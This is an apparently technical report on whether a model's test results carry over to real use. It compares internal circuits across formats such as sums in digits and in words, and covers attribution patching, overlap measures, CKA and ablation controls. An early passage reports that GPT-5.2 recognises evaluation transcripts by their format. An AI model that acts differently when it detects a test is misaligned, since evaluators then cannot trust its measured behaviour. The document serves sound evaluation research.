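Researchers outside the company usually can't see its logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. WildChat contains little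 agentic work, and about two thirds of the conversations in the paper's sample had at most two messages from the user.

Researchers can also compare a test's items with rewritten versions of them. De Varda and colleagues wrote the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Because the sums stay the same, any fall in accuracy must come from the way they are written. But rewriting covers only the variations that researchers think of.

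Synthetic cases can cover dangerous or unusual situations that appear in no log, but a model may recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as real use or evaluation. It applied the evaluation label to at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations, and to 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions, and format also confounds probes for test recognition. The simulated deployments were much harder to tell from real use. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

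The company could use its logs to learn how people phrase sums, rewrite its test items in those styles, and invent cases only for what the logs lack.

### Matching length, format and topic

Suppose a test is multiple choice but users ask open questions. On the test, the model must turn its answer into a letter from A to D. Researchers who compare the circuits the model uses in the two settings will find attention heads that handle letters only in the test circuit. They may conclude that the model reasons differently on the test, even though only the question format differs.

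To avoid this, researchers try to hold everything else constant. De Varda and colleagues balanced their sums for the number of digits, the number of terms and whether the sum involves carrying. For patching, they used pairs of prompts such as "44 + 22" and "44 − 22", and dropped any pair whose prompts differed in length, because the tokens would not line up and patching could copy a value into the wrong position. Sums in words usually take more tokens than sums in digits, so length could still explain differences between the formats.

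A stronger check is to vary task and layout independently, as Kisako and colleagues did with calculations. Researchers put the same task in two layouts and two tasks in the same layout, then see which change affects the circuit. The same design works for topic and for length, which researchers can vary by adding irrelevant text to short questions.

Strict matching can also remove differences that matter in deployment. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept only prompts with one-word answers that fitted a fixed template, so that each position always held the same type of token. They describe these constraints as standard for finding circuits. But if users write longer and messier questions, trimming those questions removes a difference that could make the model fail. Matched inputs help explain why two mechanisms differ, but researchers also need inputs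 as users write them to find out whether a test result holds in deployment.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

To compare a model's computation on different inputs, researchers have to choose a level of detail between two extremes. At the finest level, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. At the coarsest, every input matches, because all inputs pass through the same weights and the model is always predicting the next token. A full record of the computation is always available as an explanation, but as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, it is rarely concise or illuminating.

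The usual starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. For a model that adds, the problem is to return the sum. The algorithm might be to carry the 1, or to combine a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The implementation is a particular set of neurons and attention heads.

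*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic explanations can be useful at the computational level even if they are false at the algorithmic level. For example, the description "it adds the two numbers" may predict a model's answers well without describing how the model computes them.

Interpretability researchers work with finer distinctions than Marr's, and different transfer claims depend on different ones.

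| What the two runs share | Marr's level | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts: the same neurons and heads affect the answer | Implementation | Switching off certain neurons will block a behaviour for users as it did in the test |
| Features: the same patterns of activation stand for the same concepts | Algorithmic (representations) | A probe that detects a concept on test inputs will detect it on users' inputs |
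| Causal variables: the same intermediate quantities determine the answer | Algorithmic (representations and their effects) | The model will refuse users' harmful requests for the same reason as in the test |
| Algorithm: the same steps lead from input to answer | Algorithmic (whole procedure) | The model will handle combinations that nobody has tested |

A claim about average accuracy on inputs that the company can sample and mark needs none of these. For other claims, Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that how precisely researchers must identify a model's internal variables depends on what they want to do. A probe that sorts inputs into two classes can work even if the variables are mixed together, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating them. Joshi and colleagues also note that different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A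 finding that two runs share features therefore depends partly on which set the researchers obtained.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways circuits in different models can correspond: by what they do, where they sit, when they emerge in training, how they connect to other parts of the model, and which region of weight space they occupy. Only the first is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. The paper tracked attention heads that look at the previous token in four sizes of model, with nine training runs per size. The heads emerged at about the same point in training but often in different layers. Within a single model, position is easy to compare, so the open question is whether the function is the same.

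Nikankin and colleagues give an example of two runs that match at one level and differ at another. They studied three models that accept both text and images, on five tasks. In one task, the model saw a calculation such as "56 + 14" either as typed text or as a picture. On average, the circuits for text and images shared only 18% of their components, so they mostly differed at the component level.

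The researchers then divided each circuit by position into the components that process the data (the text or the picture), those that process the question, and those at the final position that produce the answer. They ran the text task with only the text circuit working normally, but replaced its components at one of these stages with those from the image circuit, and they also did the reverse. Swapping the components that process the question hardly reduced faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces, although the two sets overlapped by only 12%. The same was true of the components that produce the answer, which overlapped by 38%. Swapping the components that process the data reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components.

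A company that had tested a model on typed sums and wanted to know about photographed ones could use these results to decide where to look. The parts the model uses for the two formats overlap little throughout, but the swaps suggest looking at how it reads the picture. In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers copied the picture's activations from later layers, where they are more like those for text, back into earlier layers. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text.

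The swaps show that two sets of components have similar effects on the answer, but the steps inside them may differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) discuss a task where researchers know the steps, addition that wraps around as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had found two circuits for it, sometimes within one network. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the "clock" circuit adds the two numbers' angles, while the "pizza" circuit takes the midpoint between their two points. McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, in which neurons respond to groups of neighbouring numbers that include the answer, and the network picks the number where the groups overlap.

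Whether the two circuits count as the same depends on the claim. With $n$ numbers on the circle, the pizza's midpoint for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{n}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n}\right).$$

On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza circuit with only this circle could not distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, while a clock circuit could. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings. A company might reasonably treat the two circuits as one mechanism for a claim about average accuracy, but not for a claim about every pair of numbers. A match is easier to find at a coarser level of description, so researchers should state the level before they measure anything.

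## Measuring how much of the computation is shared

Most studies compare mechanisms by their parts, because these are the easiest to measure. Researchers score every neuron or attention head by how much it affects the model's answers in one setting, repeat this in the other setting, and check how much the highest-scoring parts overlap. De Varda and colleagues did this for sums written in digits and in words, so their results are directly relevant to the company's question.

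### Scoring every part

The scores come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". A neuron that only responds to the number 44 has the same activation on both prompts, so it scores zero. A neuron scores highly if its activation changes with the sign and that change affects the answer. The resulting "digit circuit" is therefore the set of parts that make the model more likely to output the sum than the difference. It leaves out much of what the model needs to do a sum, such as detecting that the text is a calculation.

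Researchers usually measure how strongly the model prefers one correct answer to the other. When the model is mostly wrong, this picks out the parts that would produce the right answer instead of the parts the model used. De Varda and colleagues instead measured the preference between the model's own two answers, which doesn't require marking them as right or wrong. For example, if the model gives 62 for "forty-four plus twenty-two" and 18 for the subtraction, then $M$ is the log-probability of 62 minus the log-probability of 18, rescaled as in activation patching to equal 1 on the addition, $x$, and 0 on the subtraction, $x'$. They dropped any pair on which the model gave the same answer twice, since there was then no preference to explain.

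Activation patching could now measure the effect of each neuron on $M$, but it needs a separate run for every neuron. For a model with 400,000 neurons and 2,000 sums, that is 800 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as replacing the model with a linear approximation around the second prompt. A backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train networks, gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each activation. Multiplying that rate by the distance the activation would move gives the score:

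$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x'},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the addition and 1.0 on the subtraction, and $M$ rises by 0.02 per unit of activation, the score is 0.04. Copying this neuron's value across should restore about 4% of the preference.

Each pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many neurons the model has. Nanda estimated that scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, would be about 30,000 times faster this way than with activation patching.

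### How far to trust the scores

A linear approximation assumes that the effect keeps growing at its initial rate. If the effect of the neuron above levels off halfway, copying its value restores only 2% of the preference, and the score is twice as large as it should be. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found curves of this kind in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. Attribution scores were about twice as large as the effects measured by activation patching and explained only 27% of the variance in those effects. Finding the most important parts takes only a roughly correct ranking, though, and on two of three tasks attribution patching was better than a slower method based on activation patching at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

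The size of the error varies widely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two methods on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, which can't be detected by examining the patched component alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two methods in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

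Errors matter most for parts near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which takes less compute, so a 20-head circuit built from the attribution patching scores would have left it out. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways attribution patching misses important parts. One is when a part's effects along different routes nearly cancel, which makes the estimate unreliable.

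Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order term. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ describes how the slope itself changes, the corrected estimate is

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

This correction reduced the error in nearly every case tested. In one model it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but applying it in five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. The size of the second term relative to the first also helps identify doubtful results, so researchers can screen all parts with little computation and recheck only the doubtful ones.

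Averaging over thousands of sums does not remove these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same components in the same direction on every prompt of a task. Two circuits will seem to share more than they do if it also overrates the same neurons for digits and for words, and less if it makes different mistakes in each format. Measuring some effects exactly helps with both problems. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error in average effects by at least 75%.

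### Counting shared parts

De Varda and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over all the sums in a format and kept the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for that format. To compare circuits $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number of parts in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. Values in between look lower than many readers expect, because each part that belongs to only one circuit adds to the denominator. Imagine a model with 100,000 neurons and circuits of 1,000 neurons each. If the circuits share 253 neurons, about a quarter of each, then together they contain 1,747 neurons and the index is

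$$\frac{253}{1{,}747} \approx 0.145.$$

Two random sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 10, for an index of $10/1{,}990 \approx 0.005$. An index of 0.145 is about 29 times that. Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because circuits for unrelated tasks also share parts.

The Jaccard index depends on the cut-off. If the researchers had kept the top 10% of neurons, random sets would have an index of about 0.053, so the index means little without the circuit sizes. Two circuits of different sizes can't have an index of 1, even if one contains the other. A circuit of 1,000 neurons contained in a circuit of 4,000 gives an index of 0.25, about the same as two equal-sized circuits that share 40% of their neurons.

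### Overlap and accuracy on sums in words

The study covered thirteen models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All thirteen did best on digits and worst on Italian words, and their circuits followed the same order.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
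| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column follows from the index, since two circuits of equal size with index $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their parts. The order held in all thirteen models, but this is weaker evidence than thirteen independent results, because the models were trained on similar text, which probably contained more English than Italian in every case. Accuracy also isn't proportional to overlap. The Spanish and Italian circuits overlap with the digit circuit almost equally, but the median accuracy in Spanish is more than twice that in Italian.

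Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their digit circuits tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, and the Italian figure was not statistically significant. With only thirteen models, the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.92. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but four belong to the Qwen-3 family and three are Llama models. General ability might also raise both overlap and accuracy.

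A company with a single model gets more from the results on individual sums. For each sum in words, the researchers added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit $S$:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_i.$$

The loading roughly estimates how much of the model's preference passes through the digit circuit. It can count an effect twice if one neuron acts through another in a later layer. Where a model got at least 30 sums right in a format, its right answers had higher loadings on average than its wrong ones. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Patching the circuit's real activations also predicted which sums the models got right, so the result did not depend on the linear approximation.

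A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in correctness. As described earlier, accuracy is near zero when a sum barely engages the digit circuit, but strong engagement doesn't guarantee a right answer.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the sums. In Italian, a rule that always predicts failure would be right about 93% of the time for the median model, without using any internals. In English, where the median model gets more than a third of the sums right, an accuracy near zero at low loading is much more informative. The study also scored only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so the loading may be just as high when the model has misread a number word earlier on.

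The choice of reference circuit matters too. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers built one digit circuit from 1,600 sums the model got right and another from 400 it got wrong. Loading on the first circuit correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the second, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. The second circuit was built from a quarter as many sums, which would make it noisier, but the gap suggests that researchers should build the reference circuit from inputs the model handles well.

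The circuit from each format, not just digits, predicted correctness in every other format. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.53 on samples in which the model got 80% of the sums right in every format. Circuits from word formats predicted correctness in other word formats best. These results are consistent with a shared arithmetic circuit that every format uses to some degree, but also with several partly overlapping circuits.

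### Compared with probes and the model's own uncertainty

Since a small marked sample already gives the company its average accuracy, loading is useful only if it can pick out the wrong answers among the rest, and cheaper signals might do that as well. De Varda and colleagues tested four of them on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were their probes for correctness, one reading the residual stream and the other the MLP neurons. The third was the average log-probability the model gave to its own answer. The fourth was the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answered, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. With probabilities $p_t$, entropy is

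$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

They put loading and four other signals into one regression and divided the variance it explained among them. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. Entropy accounted for much more than loading in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% versus 6.0%). Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three languages, and it added information beyond the other four signals.

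The comparison with probes bears on whether internals that cause an answer predict its quality better than internals that merely accompany it. Here the internals that cause the answer did at least as well and required no marked answers, while the probes needed 2,000 marked sums. But the probes learned only from sums written in digits, on which they were very accurate, and then had to judge sums written in words. Probes trained on marked sums in words might have beaten both. The result also comes from only one model.

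Entropy is the harder baseline to beat, because anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can compute it without access to the weights. A company that wanted a single warning sign for doubtful sums would do better with entropy. Adding loading as a second signal might catch some cases that entropy misses, since a model can be confident and wrong. Low loading would at least show that the model reached its answer without relying much on the parts it uses for digits.

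### Soft circuits

Keeping only the top 1% treats a neuron just below the cut-off as if it did nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids a cut-off by keeping a score for every connection. His soft circuit for a task assigns to each connection $e$ the average change in the model's error when he ablates it:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big].$$

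Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $M_{\{e\}}(x)$ is its output without the connection, $y$ is the right answer, and $L$ measures the error. He estimated these values with a form of attribution patching that averages the slope at several points between the two activations, which reduces the error of the straight-line estimate.

To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the connections by score in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of connection $i$, and there are $n$ connections without ties, then

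$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If four connections are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 for one task and 2, 1, 3, 4 for another, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

This measure has the opposite weakness to the Jaccard index because it counts every rank equally, and most connections in a large model barely affect any given task. Two tasks could use different important connections and still score highly because the unimportant ones fall in a similar order. Researchers can report both measures, since a disagreement would show whether the similarity is among the important connections.

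Sun calls two soft circuits α-equivalent if their similarity is at least α. The term is looser than it sounds, because A can be equivalent to B and B to C without A being equivalent to C. He also defines stability for a whole task. Researchers divide the task into subtasks, draw pairs of subtasks according to how often each occurs, and average the similarity of their circuits. If they try several ways of dividing the task, the lowest average counts, and a model is ε-stable if that value exceeds ε:

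$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathscr{P}$ is the collection of divisions and $K$ is the similarity.

Weighting by frequency suits a claim about average accuracy, but it can hide a rare failure. If one subtask makes up 1% of the inputs and its circuit has zero similarity to the others, while all other pairs match perfectly, the average is still about 0.98. A company worried about that subtask should check its similarity to the others separately.

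### Addition in one small model

Sun applied these definitions to gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters and, by his count, over 79,000 connections. He divided the addition of two numbers into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. At α = 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five clusters: subtasks where both numbers had the same number of digits, where their lengths differed by one, where the first was longer, where the second was longer, and where the second had a single digit.

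The model did not treat addition as commutative. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from sums with a longer second number, and the model did better when the first number was longer. In some cases, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different clusters, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

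Within clusters, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers grew longer. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the clusters, and the curves explained over 99% of the variance. But each curve has three adjustable parameters and describes only about eight subtasks, so a close fit is not surprising.

The clusters depend on α. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form a single cluster, and as α approaches 1 each becomes its own. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so a small change to the chosen value of 0.6 has a large effect. Sun also used a method that doesn't depend on α, which maps similar circuits near each other, and found the same groups. This supports the groups but doesn't show how similar two circuits must be before a test result carries over.

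A company that had tested this model only on sums with a longer first number would have overestimated its accuracy on sums with a longer second number. The company could have seen from the circuits that it needed to test those sums separately. It could also have found this out by swapping the numbers in a few hundred test items, which is much simpler once someone has thought of it. Soft circuits are more useful for searching through many possible ways to divide a task when nobody has reason to suspect a particular one.

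### When different circuits are the right result

Sun's second study shows why low similarity is not always a bad sign. He gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions to evaluate. In expressions that use only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, so the model could use the same circuit with or without them. It used significantly different circuits, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses.

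Parentheses can matter once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The model also used different circuits for these expressions with and without parentheses, but its accuracy held steady. Different circuits therefore accompanied failure on one set of expressions and steady accuracy on another. To interpret the measurement, researchers have to know whether the inputs being compared require the same computation. Sums in digits and words do, at least once the model has identified which numbers to add.

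The third study compared answers with and without chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and Sun divided the statements at random into five sets. With chain of thought, the models were more accurate and their circuits for the five sets were more alike. But Sun acknowledges that the sets are not true subtasks. Random sets do not differ in kind, so the comparison measures how much the scores vary from sample to sample. Chain of thought also makes answers longer, which provides more tokens to average over and might make the scores steadier without any change in how the model reasons.

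De Varda and colleagues' study is better evidence for judging transfer because it covers more models and predicts results on individual inputs. Sun's study adds a way to compare many kinds of input without choosing a reference circuit, though he acknowledges that two different soft circuits can implement the same procedure.

### Comparing representations

Other measures ignore which parts affect the answer and compare the patterns of activation themselves. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers record $X$, the activations of a layer on $m$ inputs in one setting, and $Y$, the activations on $m$ matching inputs in the other. Each row is an input and each column a neuron. After subtracting the mean of each column, they compute

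$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *MIPIC* (2026) explains it as a comparison of pairwise similarities. If "44 + 22" and "45 + 22" produce similar activations in digits, and their counterparts do so in words, this raises the score. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, follows the same idea: it tabulates how similar each pair of inputs looks to each system, then correlates the two tables. Both methods need matched rows, so the company could use them on rewritten test items but not on raw logs of unrelated conversations.

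CKA doesn't change if researchers rotate the activations, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. That is useful for comparing two networks, whose neurons have no natural counterparts. Within one model it discards exactly what circuit overlap measures. Take a layer with two neurons. On digits the first neuron varies across the sums according to a column of values $u$ with mean zero, and the second stays at zero. On words they swap roles, so that

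$$X = (u, 0), \qquad Y = (0, u).$$

The numerator and denominator of CKA are both $(u^{\top}u)^2$, so CKA is 1. But the two formats share no active neurons, so the Jaccard index of their active neurons is 0.

Small samples can also inflate the score. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can report spurious similarity when there are many neurons for each input. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with $n$ columns and $m$ rows, the expected score is roughly

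$$\frac{n}{n+m},$$

so 8,000 neurons and 2,000 sums would give about 0.8. Real activations have much more structure than random numbers, which usually makes the inflation smaller, but the example shows why a raw score needs a baseline. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no estimator of CKA is right on average for every case, and they propose a related distance that has one.

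### Why a high score can mislead

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether CKA detects a change in internal organisation. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some networks they added a training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits, while accuracy stayed near 98.5%. With 20 networks of each kind, CKA averaged 0.976 both among the ordinary networks and between the ordinary and specialised ones.

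The two kinds of network nevertheless worked differently. In the specialised networks, different digits relied on more separate sets of neurons, and neurons for the same digit had stronger connections with each other. On heavily blurred images, the ordinary networks got 31.8% right and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small, but it appeared on inputs unlike those in training, where the company would most want a warning. The experiment shows that CKA can be very high even when the computation differs. It compared separate small networks, though, so it doesn't show how often CKA would miss a change of computation within one language model.

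*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that as the similarity of two representations, measured by CKA or a related method, approaches its maximum, a simple classifier almost always performs about as well on one as on the other. This is consistent with the blurred-digit result, because both of Bertram and colleagues' groups classified ordinary digits equally well and had similar representations of those images. A high score is evidence that the same information is available on the inputs researchers compared, but it doesn't establish how the network will use that information or what will happen on other inputs.

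How a network learned can also affect what the score measures. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute two features each, some easier than others. The networks represented some features more strongly than others, which skewed comparisons of which networks computed the same features. A language model might represent the topic of a message much more strongly than an intermediate step in a sum, so two runs could score highly mainly because they share a topic.

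Low CKA scores are also hard to interpret. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling features can lower CKA even when the representations agree in every respect that matters to the function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly proves that in simplified networks without nonlinear steps, internal similarities can change freely while outputs stay the same. A company that can run both formats through one model and score its neurons can use CKA to quickly find layers where the two formats produce similar representations, then use circuit overlap to check whether the model also relies on the same neurons there.

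## Checking that the overlap means something

Suppose the company finds that its model's circuits for digits and for words share a quarter of their neurons. Circuits for two unrelated tasks might share just as many. To interpret the figure, the company has to measure the overlap for other pairs of inputs, including some where it knows that the mechanisms differ.

Li and Subramani point out that an attention head can belong to the circuits for two tasks because the tasks use the same procedure, or because the model depends on that head for nearly everything it does. Researchers have often taken shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that two circuits in GPT-2 Medium had 78% of their attention heads in common. One was for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John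 went to the store, John gave a drink to" (the answer is "Mary"), and the other was for a task about coloured objects.

### A floor and a ceiling

The simplest comparison is with chance. If each circuit contains a fraction $k$ of the model's parts, two random circuits of that size have an expected Jaccard index of about

$$\frac{k}{2-k}.$$

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built circuits from the top 5% of connections between components. Two random circuits of that size would have an expected overlap of about 0.026, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

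The random sets should also have the same mix of component types as the circuits. Gemma 2 2B, which Sun also studied, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a random tenth of its 234 components would include two or three MLP blocks. But when Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring tenth for each prompt, the resulting task circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 MLP blocks would share 18 or 19 on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.73, whereas random sets drawn without regard to component type would have an index of about 0.05. In Li and Subramani's counts, the circuits for two different tasks in this model share about 20 components, hardly more than the 18 or 19 expected by chance.

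The overlap also has a ceiling, usually well below 1, because researchers estimate each circuit from a limited number of prompts, and two samples of the same kind of prompt give somewhat different circuits. Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one kind of input into two halves, found a circuit on each, and measured an overlap of only 0.58 between them. The ceiling for full sets may be a little higher, since circuits found on fewer prompts are noisier. Even so, an overlap of 0.5 is close to the most that researchers could expect from this method.

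### Switching off another task's circuit

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks to separate the parts that matter for one task from the parts that matter for all. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the Mary-and-John task, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

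For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the parts that appear in at least half of these. They define reuse as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

High reuse means the model relies on much the same parts from one prompt to the next. Without it, the task's circuit poorly describes what the model does on any single prompt.

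Their second measure, necessity, builds on the random control described earlier, a matched set $R$ from outside the circuit. If $\text{acc}(X)$ is the model's accuracy on new prompts after researchers ablate $X$, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that they ablate nothing. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right, 65% after losing the random set and 20% after losing the addition circuit. The necessity of that circuit is 45/90, or 0.5.

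The third measure is the specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

In the example, removing the addition circuit lowers the model's score on sums by 70 points. If removing the circuit for another task lowers that score by 69 points on average, the gap is only 1 point, and the "addition circuit" is hardly specific to addition.

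Li and Subramani took these measurements at two levels of detail and scored parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is attribution patching with an averaged slope, as in Sun's study. RelP (relevance patching) calculates the slope by different rules meant to bring the estimate closer to the effect of real patching.

| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
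|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur reliably, but switching off the circuit for science questions hurts performance on addition about as much as switching off the circuit for addition. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is close to zero.

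The random control is weak for circuits that contain all of a model's MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average prompt's circuit for addition contains all 28, which leaves none outside it for a random set of the same composition. The measured necessity of such circuits may therefore be too high. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares the circuits of real tasks with each other.

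Setting activations to zero could also distort the results. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that real activations are rarely zero, so zeroing them can harm a model by giving later layers values they never normally receive. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with each part set to its average activation instead. The contrast remained, with a gap under EAP-IG of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

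Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and separated the components found in both circuits from those found in only one. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt performance on the other tasks at least as much as on their own. The most useful result for the company is that addition was an exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% on the other tasks. The company could therefore remove from its digit circuit every component that also appears in an unrelated task's circuit, then measure how much of the remainder the word circuit contains.

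### What recurs from prompt to prompt

Few neurons recur across prompts, but those that do are important. They make up about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, yet removing them lowers the model's accuracy by about half, beyond the drop from the random control. The other 96% varies from prompt to prompt. An overlap between two average circuits therefore covers a small shared set of neurons and leaves out most of what the model uses on any one sum.

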